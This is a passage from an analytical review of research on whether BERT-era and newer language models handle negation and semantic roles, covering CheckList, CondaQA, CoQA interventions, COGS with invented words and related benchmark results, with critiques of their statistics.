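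Training on affirmative statements plus one type of negation gave mixed results on another type. After training on negations of a whole clause ("is not", "are never"), Vicuna got only 34.6% of statements like "Bricks are made of clay in no context" right. When the training and test types were swapped, it got about 95% right. García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that the models don't generalise negation. That is slightly too strong for these numbers, though Vicuna also failed to apply what it learned from one sentence pattern to the others.

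### Did BERT have the knowledge all along?

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, came closest to distinguishing missing knowledge of semantic roles from unused knowledge. After fine-tuning on ordinary inference examples, BERT tends to predict that "The lawyer saw the actor" implies "The actor saw the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Either BERT did not learn the necessary grammar in pretraining, or it did but the fine-tuning examples did not train it to use that grammar for inference.

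If BERT lacks knowledge of negation or roles, it should need many training examples and learn each construction separately. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from the training data and labelled each result as not following from the original. They added between 101 and 1,215 of these pairs to 297,000 ordinary ones. With the largest set, BERT's accuracy on challenge pairs whose sentences share the same words but don't follow from each other rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on ordinary test pairs didn't change. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the gain came from the grammar of the added pairs.

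The gain also extended to constructions that weren't in the added examples. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which doesn't imply that the doctors saw the manager. This is good evidence that BERT already represented who did what in simple active sentences but had not been using that information for this task.

On passive challenge sentences, however, BERT still got only 13% right after training with the largest number of swapped pairs, and 1% when Min and colleagues added passives instead. They suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a strong grasp of passives.

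The extra training made BERT worse on pairs where the shared words did signal a valid inference. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) found that BERT learned to reason about phrases such as "more than 7 years" but failed when the numbers came from a different range. They argue that training and test examples should deliberately differ in such respects, because otherwise a model may simply have learned the quirks of one dataset.

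Min and colleagues repeated their best training procedure 15 times for each number of added examples. The repetition matters because scores can vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference data, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

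Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci ran each version only once. Their test questions resemble the training questions, so their scores probably vary less than the challenge scores of those 100 models. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 10-point gain on NEG, but it could easily explain much of the 2.9-point gain on SRL−. To show that BERT had lacked knowledge of roles, they would also have needed to train it on some constructions and test it on others. Min and colleagues did this, but Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci's role labels covered every construction in CoQA.

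## What do purpose-built question-answering tests find?

Questions in different CoQA categories differ in much more than negation or the order of roles. Other researchers have written new questions or edited the passages so that the right answer depends on a factor they control. BERT-era models do far worse on these tests than on CoQA, though not always because of negation or roles.

### CheckList

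Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took their method from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, starts from a list of abilities such as negation and semantic roles. For each ability, the tester tries to write three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For instance, a model that classifies opinions should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
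- An invariance test changes something irrelevant. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted opinion.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted opinion more positive.

The second and third types don't need an answer key, so testers can run them on ordinary unlabelled text. All the CheckList tests of negation and roles described below belong to the first type.

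Testers usually write a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and a list of fillers for each slot, and software generates every combination. Three lists of ten fillers give 1,000 sentences. The software also uses RoBERTa to suggest fillers. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests words like "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

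### Who is not an actor?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT-large model already fine-tuned on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model scored an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, about as well as people do, but it often failed on very short passages.

| Passage | Question | Correct | BERT-large | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. | Who is a writer? | Rebecca | Aaron | 67.5% |
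| Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. | Who is not an actor? | Aaron | Mark | 100% |
| Richard bothers Elizabeth. | Who is bothered? | Elizabeth | Richard | 60.8% |
| Jose hates Lisa. Kevin is hated by Lisa. | Who hates Kevin? | Lisa | Jose | 95.7% |

*One example from each test, with the failure rate that Ribeiro and colleagues measured over the whole test.*

Each question has two plausible answers, so random guessing would fail about half the time. The 60.8% failure rate for subjects and objects is close to that. The 100% and 95.7% rates are much worse than guessing, so BERT must be following some rule that gives the wrong answer. For "Who is not an actor?", it could be picking the person described as an actor and ignoring "not". For "Who hates Kevin?", it could be picking the name in front of "hates".

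The failure rate for negated passages also depends on the words in the template. In passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", BERT wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not a doctor and the man was, it failed 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where BERT wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

This is a clear case of lexical memorisation. The sentences differ only in the names and the profession, so a model that used "not" should do about equally well on all of them. A tester who had tried only "Mary is not a doctor, John is" would have concluded that BERT understands negation almost perfectly.

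### High scores on ordinary negated sentences

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning them to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. About 18% of the sentences in the ordinary test contain a negation, and the models got 91.5% and 93.9% of these right, about a percentage point below their overall scores.

The template tests were less favorable, especially to BERT. BERT failed 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", while RoBERTa failed 7.2%. When a neutral phrase separated the negation from the word it applies to, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% and RoBERTa 30.2%. On short sentences like "The food is not poor", the failure rates were 13.2% and 2.6%. Both models failed over 95% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which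 should be neutral, but their training data had no neutral examples, so this is not good evidence about negation.

Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which would explain why a model can do well on the negated ones without using the negation correctly.

A third task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base scored about 91% on the ordinary test, higher than people score. RoBERTa never confused "How can I become a biased person?" with "How can I become a person who is not biased?" But it answered 88.6% of pairs incorrectly when the negation and an opposite cancel out, as in "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A model that labeled two questions as different whenever only one contained "not" would produce both results.

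RoBERTa did even worse on semantic roles. It judged every pair of questions like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" to have the same meaning. It judged 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" to have different meanings, although they mean the same.

### Are the templates a fair test?

One objection to CheckList is that a model may fail because it is unfamiliar with passages like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor.", which people don't normally write. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that purpose-built tests often don't resemble real data, and they offer CheckList as a complement to ordinary tests.

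Another objection is that the fine-tuning data may contain no questions of this kind. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) cites earlier work which found that many SQuAD questions can be answered by picking a phrase of the right type near the question's key words. Training on such questions does little to teach a model to take "not" into account. Liu and colleagues, who proposed inoculation by fine-tuning, would attribute the resulting failures to the training data.

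Other CheckList results bear on these objections. BERT-large failed only 26.2% of items such as "Jonathan bought a truck. Isabella bought a hamster. Who bought an animal?" These have the same format as the question about the actor, so the format alone can't explain a failure rate of 100%. But it failed 82.4% of items such as "There is a tiny purple box in the room. What size is the box?", answering "purple". That question involves neither negation nor roles. I think the tests show that this BERT, after fine-tuning on SQuAD, ignores "not" in simple questions, but they don't show that pretraining left it unable to use "not".

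### CondaQA

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, avoided both problems by editing real passages and supplying training questions of the same kind as the test questions. They built the collection in four steps:

1. They took 1,289 passages from English Wikipedia that contain a negation cue. The collection has 219 different cues, including affixes and phrases such as "in the absence of".
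2. A crowd worker chose one of ten passages and rewrote it in three ways.
3. The same worker wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implies, then answered them for the original and for each rewritten passage.
4. For the development and test sets, five people answered every question. The researchers kept the questions on which at least four agreed, and some "don't know" questions that they checked themselves.

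This produced 14,182 pairs of questions and answers. Nearly all the answers in the test set are "yes", "no" or "don't know".

The three rewritten versions are:

- **Paraphrase.** The meaning stays the same but the wording of the negation changes, for example from "an uncommon form of the disease" to "a rare form of the disease".
- **Change of scope.** The cue stays but applies to something else. One passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a musician's possessions "with the exception of a guitar" and a car. In the edited version, only the car survives. The answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" changes from "yes" to "no".
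- **Removal of the negation.** The negated statement becomes affirmative. In the passage about the fire, this would mean that the guitar and the car burned too.

Changing the scope altered the answer to 70.6% of questions, and removing the negation altered it for 77.7%.

Edited text can contain accidental clues, so Ravichander and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict the type of edit from the passage alone. It was right 34.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They also found that GPT, an early language model, assigned the edited passages about the same probability as the originals.

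### Getting all four versions right

The main score is group consistency, the share of questions a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. A model that always outputs "no" gets 47.8% of individual answers right, but its group consistency is 1.4%.

| Model | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 47.8 | 1.4 |
| Model given the question and the cue, but no passage | 56.8 | 14.9 |
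| BERT-large | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 770 million parameters | 66.7 | 30.2 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 3 billion parameters | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| InstructGPT, with worked examples | 66.3 | 27.3 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 |

*Scores in per cent on the CondaQA test set, as Ravichander and colleagues measured them.*

All the models except InstructGPT were fine-tuned on CondaQA's 5,832 training questions. UnifiedQA had also learned from 20 other question-answering datasets, which helped a lot.

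BERT-large did worse than always answering "no", and RoBERTa-large did worse than a model that never saw the passage. Both evidently learned very little about the task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle negation in particular. The questions are also hard for reasons other than negation, since they average 24 words and require common sense. One asks whether a consumer who wants the eye-health benefits of certain nutrients should choose palm oil by its colour, and a model could understand the negation in "unprocessed" and still answer wrongly.

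The human scores are probably a little too high, because they come from the same people whose agreement decided which questions to keep. If at least four out of five people agree on a question, human accuracy on it is automatically at least 80%. But this can't explain a 40-point gap in group consistency.

The errors of the best model, the larger UnifiedQA, are better evidence about negation. Ravichander and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers when the scope of the negation changed. The model was right 91.0% of the time when the correct answer stayed the same, but only 63.2% of the time when it changed. The common sense a question requires stays roughly the same across versions, so most of this difference probably comes from not following the change in scope.

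They also report that when removing the negation changed the correct answer, the model changed its own answer in 43.5% of cases. This doesn't quite fit their other numbers. Removing the negation changed the correct answer in 1,080 of about 1,400 groups. If the model changed its answer in only 43.5% of those, it could have been right on both versions in at most 56.5% of all groups, but the reported figure is 57.2%. Perhaps 43.5% is the share of cases where the model failed to change its answer, which would fit much better.

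### Changing the evidence in CoQA stories

In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) call a model semantically faithful if its answers follow from what the text means, so that its answer changes when the text stops supporting it. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model XLNet on CoQA, then changed the part of the story that contained the answer.

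In the first experiment, the researchers deleted the sentences containing the rationale (the highlighted evidence) and cut off the rest of the story so that the information wouldn't appear again. The correct answer was then "unknown". Extractive models can only give the original answer if it is still in the text, so they put the bare answer back at the end. One story ended with the unconnected words "paper carrier bag".

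After the deletion, all the models still gave the original answer in around half of cases. BERT-large's answers matched it exactly 57.8% of the time, down from 72.1% before the deletion.

But an answer left at the end of the story is an obvious choice, even for a reader who suspects that something is missing. In a variant of the test, GPT-3.5 wrote an unrelated sentence containing the answer. A story about a mother who packed a lunch for a fishing trip now ended with "I packed them a lunch for their long road trip." Asked what the mother did, RoBERTa-large still answered "packed them a lunch". Exact matches fell to 46.3% for BERT-large and 32.0% for RoBERTa-large, so leaving the bare phrase at the end had inflated the first results.

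Only 1.3% of CoQA's training questions have "unknown" as the answer, so training did little to teach the models to give it. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore retrained them on stories with the evidence deleted. RoBERTa-large then answered "unknown" about 95% of the time after a deletion and 94% of the time when GPT-3.5 had added a sentence. For BERT-large, the figures were 94% and 52%, which suggests it had partly learned to recognise a loose phrase at the end of a story. The retraining barely affected most of the models' scores on ordinary stories.

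In the second experiment, the researchers rewrote the evidence for 275 yes/no questions so that the correct answer flipped.

| Model | Original story | Rewritten story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8 | 61.8 | 47.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 |

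*Percentage of questions answered correctly, as Chaturvedi and colleagues measured it.*

Training on deleted evidence made no significant difference here.

Only 72 of the 275 edits in this "negation intervention" added or removed "no" or "not", and only about 25 did little else. The models generally handled those simple cases. RoBERTa-large failed to switch its answer in 73 cases, only six of which were simple. The other edits replace one statement with another that conflicts with the old answer. For instance, "a door was apparently kicked in" became a door that was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The question is whether somebody broke into the house, and I'm not sure that "no" follows from the new text. So these results are better evidence that models miss contradictions than that they ignore "not".

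The third experiment is closer to semantic roles, although it tests which property belongs to which object. Given "The blue car was standing in front of a red house", the models had to answer questions such as "Was the car red?" BERT-base always said "no". BERT-large got 95.2% right, but only 77.3% when the question was "Was there a red car?" Replacing "there" with "the", which makes the question ungrammatical, raised its score to 98.1%. Its answers therefore depended on a word that doesn't affect which object is red. RoBERTa-large varied much less, scoring 99.4%, 95.0% and 99.8% on the three versions.

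### More pretraining on negation

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, tried to improve the models by further pretraining them on two tasks that involve negation. The tasks don't need human labels because a program can generate the examples from Wikipedia.

The first task, which Tan and Blanco later used, is to predict from one sentence whether the next will contain a negation. In the other, the model sees two sentences and predicts whether the second really follows the first. The program creates the false examples by adding or removing a negation. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true next sentence is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". To get this right, a model has to connect the negation to the meaning of the previous sentence. In a manual check of 100 sentences, the program had reversed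 96 correctly.

The researchers continued pretraining on up to a million sentence pairs, then fine-tuned each model on CondaQA. The second task worked better in most cases.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 57.3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
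| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 |

*CondaQA scores before and after continued pretraining on the second task, as Rezaei and Blanco measured them.*

The program only adds and removes "not", "n't" and "never", so the gains on a test with over 200 negation cues are encouraging. However, BERT-large also improved on the passages from which the negation had been removed, from 47.8% to 52.7%, so the gains aren't specific to negated text.

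The two groups also got different scores from RoBERTa-large without extra pretraining, 54.1% in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments and 64.9% in Rezaei and Blanco's. This gap of almost 11 points presumably comes from differences in fine-tuning, and it is more than three times the gain from pretraining on negation.

Tan and Blanco raised a RoBERTa-large from 54.1% to 68.0% with the first task, using only examples whose next sentence contained an affixal cue such as "unable" or no cue at all. This gain is much larger than Rezaei and Blanco's, but much of it may come from the weak starting point, since the two models end at almost the same score.

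The paper's control experiment supports this. It continued the pretraining with ordinary sentence pairs, without any focus on negation, and the paper concludes that this substantially reduces performance. Performance did fall for the Llama models on CondaQA, but RoBERTa-large rose to 63.9%, so about 10 points of its 14-point gain came without any training on negation.

Affixal cues helped more than "not" and other single words in all four of the models Tan and Blanco mainly tested, even when each type had six cues with equal numbers of examples. Tan and Blanco think this is because models already handle single-word negation fairly well. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, improved at most from 58.9% to 59.6%, which is not statistically significant.

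### Large models on CondaQA

Gill and colleagues seem to have reported the most recent CondaQA scores for large models, in May 2025. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the development set, without fine-tuning.

| | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original passages | 72.4 | 78.8 | 91.9 |
| Group consistency, all passages in one chat | 45.9 | 48.5 | 81.6 |
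| Group consistency, a separate chat for each passage | 40.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 |

*Scores in per cent, as Gill and colleagues report them.*

When a model is given all the versions in one chat, it can detect the changes between them. Separate chats are closer to how the fine-tuned models were tested, and in that setting neither large model beat the 42.2% scored by the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA. The comparison is rough because UnifiedQA had trained on CondaQA and was evaluated on the test set rather than the development set. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5 scored between 37% and 40% in a single chat, but on only a few dozen groups.

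Some of the gap between models and people may come from the questions. Gill and colleagues asked 16 researchers and doctoral students to judge a sample of CondaQA. The judges considered only 58% of the original questions valid under the writing instructions, which require a question to target what the negation implies. Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for the same passages. All five models were more accurate on the new questions about the unedited passages, by 0.4 to 14 points. The new questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words instead of 27, and Ravichander and colleagues had already found that UnifiedQA did worse on longer questions. Part of CondaQA's difficulty therefore probably comes from how elaborate its questions are.

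These models are now nearly two years old, and newer ones may do much better, but the evidence from 2026 comes from a different kind of test. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses families of reworded logic questions and, like group consistency, counts a family only if the model gets every version right. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 86.6% of families overall but only 50% of those with nested negation, where one negation falls inside the scope of another. Its next weakest category was at 84%. Turning on reasoning helped with nested negation but caused new errors with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), and the overall score stayed at 86.6%. The paper notes that its questions are controlled rewordings, not natural text.

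## Are correct answers worked out from the sentence or recalled from familiar word combinations?

When BERT-large identifies the man as the doctor even though the passage rules him out, the mistake is good evidence that it relied on a familiar association. A correct answer, such as that the dog bit the postman, is much harder to interpret, because the model could have worked it out from the sentence or recalled a familiar word combination. Researchers had the same problem before transformers, with programs that classified pairs of words.

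### Word pairs and noun compounds

In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues examined classifiers that receive two words and decide how their meanings relate, for example whether the second word names a category that includes the first, as "animal" does for "cat". If the right answer is yes for most training pairs that end in "animal", a classifier can learn to answer yes whenever "animal" comes second, without comparing the two words. It would then also accept "violin" and "animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation and concluded that the classifiers had mostly learned which single words tend to take part in a relation, rather than the relation itself.

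Noun compounds raise the same difficulty. The first noun gives the source in "olive oil" but the purpose in "baby oil", so a program has to work out how the two nouns relate. Shwartz and Waterson (2018), in *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, note that earlier programs seemed to succeed by memorising typical words for each relation, and that their scores were mediocre when a test prevented this.

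Fares, Oepen and Velldal (2018), in *Transfer and Multi-Task Learning for Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation*, measured the effect on a small network with one vector for each noun. They trained it on 6,932 compounds and tested it on 1,759 others, some of which contained nouns that were not in the training data.

| Test compounds | Number | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,759 | 23.3% |
| First noun new | 351 | 27.9% |
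| Second noun new | 286 | 39.5% |
| Both nouns new | 72 | 50.0% |

The labels here resemble those of *The Proposition Bank*, and 73% of the test compounds have the label Arg1. Always answering "Arg1" would have been wrong 27.1% of the time, and the network beat this by less than four percentage points. The unseen compounds it classified correctly mostly had the most frequent labels.

A second set of labels includes time and purpose. Many nouns in the time compounds occurred with no other label, and the network learned time comparatively well. Purpose was more common in the training data, but over 70% of its nouns also occurred in compounds with the most frequent label, and the network never predicted purpose. This is what one would expect if the network learned which nouns go with which labels. But Fares and colleagues found that their models also labelled some compounds correctly where memorisation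 was impossible, so they conclude only that they cannot rule out some degree of memorisation.

### The cereal that won the race

In one CoQA story, food and kitchen utensils behave like people, and some cereal is winning a race in a bowl of milk. Asked "who is a good swimmer?", BERT named a human character from the beginning of the text. When Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT answered correctly.

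Replacing the breakfast food with "Mark" changes only the participant and leaves the grammar and the event the same. With this change, BERT could connect winning a race in milk with being a good swimmer, and it chose Mark over the person named at the beginning. So it could make the inference, and it wasn't just picking the first human in the text. It failed when the right answer to a "who" question was a breakfast food. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci take this as a sign that BERT relies more on what kind of thing a noun usually refers to than on the relations in the sentence.

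One story is little evidence, and expecting a person after "who" is a sensible habit that human readers share. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci therefore looked for similar cases across the development set. Their procedure for finding "surprising entities" (SURP) was:

1. Use a program to find the proper nouns in the rationale, the part of the passage that supports the answer.
2. Hide each one and ask BERT for the probability of the original word.
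3. Count the question as SURP if that probability is below 0.00005.

| | Questions | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURP | 433 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| Overall | 7,983 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 66.6 |

*F1 scores on the CoQA development set, as Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci measured them.*

All three models score lower on SURP than on the remaining 7,550 questions, but the gaps for RoBERTa and BERT could easily be chance. RoBERTa's gap is 2.8 points and BERT's is 3.0, with standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.2. Only DistilBERT's gap of 8.1 points is clearly larger than its standard error of 2.4.

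The category also doesn't cover the cereal error, because "cereal" is a common noun and would qualify only if the program had mistaken it for a name. Proper nouns are also hard to predict in ordinary sentences. A uniform distribution over BERT's vocabulary would give each entry a probability of about 0.00003, not far below the threshold. A question about a fisherman called Asta could count as surprising although nothing odd happens in it. SURP mostly measures how models handle unpredictable names, and a model can handle them well without being able to accept an unlikely agent.

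Extra training aimed at SURP did little to improve scores on it. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci created 5,880 more training examples by replacing surprising names with ones to which BERT assigned a high probability. After training on these examples, DistilBERT scored 0.4 points higher on SURP and RoBERTa scored 1.1 points lower.

### What a pretrained model has already seen

Fares and colleagues could list every noun in their training data. This is hard to do for a pretrained transformer, which is trained on billions of words before any experiment begins. A researcher may keep a word combination out of the fine-tuning data without knowing how often it appeared in the pretraining data.

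Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing words. A child who sees a picture of a "wug" and says "wugs" for two of them must know how English plurals work, whereas a child who says "slugs" may have heard the word before.

Tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts, often use real words. In one of them, COGS, a model translates sentences into formulas that list who did what. For "Emma liked the hedgehog", the formula has Emma as the agent and the hedgehog as the theme, which is roughly the patient. The COGS training set contains "hedgehog" only once, as part of a subject, and the test uses it as an object. A model trained only on this set has to combine what it learned about the word "hedgehog" with what it learned about objects. T5, a Google model, was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly include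 "hedgehog" as an object many times.

A 2022 experiment tested how much this matters. The researchers replaced the words that COGS controls in this way with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In a second version, they added new entries to T5's vocabulary, each starting with a random vector. They then fine-tuned T5 on the changed training set until it had learned every example that introduced one of the new words.

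| Controlled words | Full generalisation test | New kind of context | Same kind of context as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Invented strings | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New vocabulary entries | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |

*Accuracy of T5-base on COGS, in per cent. The full test also includes new sentence structures.*

The researchers conclude that earlier studies overestimated T5's compositional generalisation by 14 to 19 points, judging by the invented strings, or by about 51 points, judging by the new vocabulary entries.

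The table supports a weaker conclusion for the strings. T5 also made many more errors with them when the word stayed in the kind of context it had in training, and its accuracy there was no higher than in new contexts. So most of the fall in accuracy seems to come from T5's difficulty with odd strings, and the experiment doesn't isolate how much T5 had gained from reading about hedgehogs.

With the new vocabulary entries, by contrast, accuracy fell from 79.3% in familiar contexts to 36.8% in new ones. But pretraining itself lowered accuracy here, since a smaller T5 scored 28% on the full test after its normal pretraining and 75% without any. If pretraining had only inflated scores by showing the model the right combinations in advance, removing that advantage should have left the two scores about equal. Pretraining apparently made it harder for T5 to use vectors unlike those of any word it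 had read. The 51 points therefore overstate the role of memory with ordinary words.

The harm didn't grow steadily with the amount of text, either. Versions pretrained on 50 million, 100 million and a billion tokens of Wikipedia scored 52%, 79% and 72%.

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found another reason to doubt that exposure explains everything. Language models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, still generalised significantly better on the English-language benchmark COGS than models without pretraining. Such data can hardly have taught them which English nouns occur as objects. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse, so the benefit does depend on the kind of pretraining data.

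### Replacing the words in other tests

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the experiment as part of a larger comparison. They asked whether tests that all claim to measure compositional generalisation agree about which models are good at it. They used four datasets:

- SCAN turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into sequences of actions.
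- COGS turns sentences into formulas.
- GeoQuery turns geography questions into database queries.
- Spider does the same for questions about many other databases.

Each dataset has several ways of splitting its examples into training and test sets, 18 in total across the datasets. Sun and colleagues tested six models on all of them. T5 and BART were pretrained, and the other four, including an ordinary transformer, were trained from scratch.

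They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the models' scores on two tests, which is 1 when both tests put the models in the same order. The average over all 153 pairs of tests was 0.22, and only 10 pairs reached 0.7. When they repeated the same test with different random starts, the average was 0.76, so chance variation in training accounts for only part of the disagreement. Tests with the same definition of compositionality but different data agreed slightly less (0.32) than tests with the same data but different definitions (0.38).

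They then replaced words with invented strings in two GeoQuery tests and one SCAN test. Accuracy dropped sharply for the pretrained models but not for the models trained from scratch, as one would expect if pretraining had given an advantage on the real words. The replacement also changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the model rankings on an original test and its changed version was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery, 0.59 to 0.60 for COGS and only 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN. Six models form only 15 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes the correlation by 0.13, so small differences between these figures mean little.

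One SCAN result shows that exposure to a word in pretraining isn't enough for success. The test withholds "jump" from all longer commands in the training data. T5 scored 95.0%, while the four models trained from scratch scored between 0% and 0.4%. Earlier exposure to "jump" may have helped T5, but BART, which is also pretrained and must also have encountered the word often, scored only 0.4%.

### Larger models and longer training

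Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) argue the other side in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They studied one shortcut, lexical overlap, in which a model judges two texts by how many words they share. They fine-tuned models on ordinary inference examples and tested them on pairs with high overlap. In half of the pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, as when "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". In the other half it gives the wrong answer, as in Min and colleagues' pair about the lawyer and the actor.

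| Model | Passes through the training data | Ordinary test | Overlap helps | Overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

*Median accuracy over six runs, in per cent, as Bandel and colleagues measured it.*

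RoBERTa-large had almost stopped using the shortcut after six passes, but its score on the ordinary test rose by only 1.5 points.

Longer training helped BERT-base less, reducing its reliance on overlap but barely improving its accuracy. Bandel and colleagues measure that reliance by the gap between the last two columns, which shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points. But it shrank partly because BERT-base got much worse on the pairs where overlap helps. Its average accuracy over both halves rose from about 50%, which is chance, to 53%.

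The improvement also depends on the task. For paraphrases, the misleading pairs swap words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The best model, ELECTRA-large, rejected only 42.0% of these pairs and had an overall accuracy of 56.6%. Another task uses questions that share many words with a passage that doesn't answer them. On these, a larger ELECTRA scored 71.4% and a smaller one 53.7%, but longer training made almost no difference.

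Bandel and colleagues suspect that the larger models' advantage comes from pretraining. They ranked 3,000 sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then compared the perplexity of base and large models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were 4% and 8% better than the base versions on probable sentences, and 15% and 33% better on improbable ones.

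### Same words, different meaning, in newer models

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the same weakness in the vectors inside newer models. Each test item has three texts: a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. A model passes if the vectors for the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's vector.

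They applied this to every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and to two models trained specifically to produce vectors that reflect meaning. Shared words led to errors in every layer. The later layers did better, and instruction tuning improved them further, but many errors remained in the harder of the two test sets.

The two specialised models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity. They struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as colour, or a relation, such as which entity is the subject and which is the object.

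Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore and BARTScore, two programs that use pretrained models to rate summaries by meaning. For each document, they had a language model write a text that reused much of the document's wording but was not a proper summary. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases, and BARTScore did so in 20%.

These results are directly relevant to search engines and scoring programs, which compare vectors. They are weaker evidence about how a model answers questions. One of the two methods for getting a sentence vector averages the sentence's token vectors, which can hide who did what even if the individual vectors contain that information. A model that generates an answer can use the individual vectors.

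### Invented words in 2026

Bonial, Post and colleagues returned to the psychologists' method in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They compared judgements about sentences made of ordinary English words with judgements about sentences containing invented words, because a model can't have memorised how people use an invented word.

Their first experiment relied on the fact that people often name a container to mean its contents, as in "Mary drained the bottle", while the reverse, "Mary broke the wine", sounds wrong. In the version with invented words, four sentences first establish whether the new noun names a container or a substance. In one example, Jim rinses a "glempkit", corks it and lifts it by the rim, so it must be a container, and then he sips it. In the contrasting example, Jim blends a "tropmir" with milk and spreads it across dough, so it must be a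 substance, and then he chips it. Two human annotators preferred the sentence that used a container for its contents in 94% of 60 pairs.

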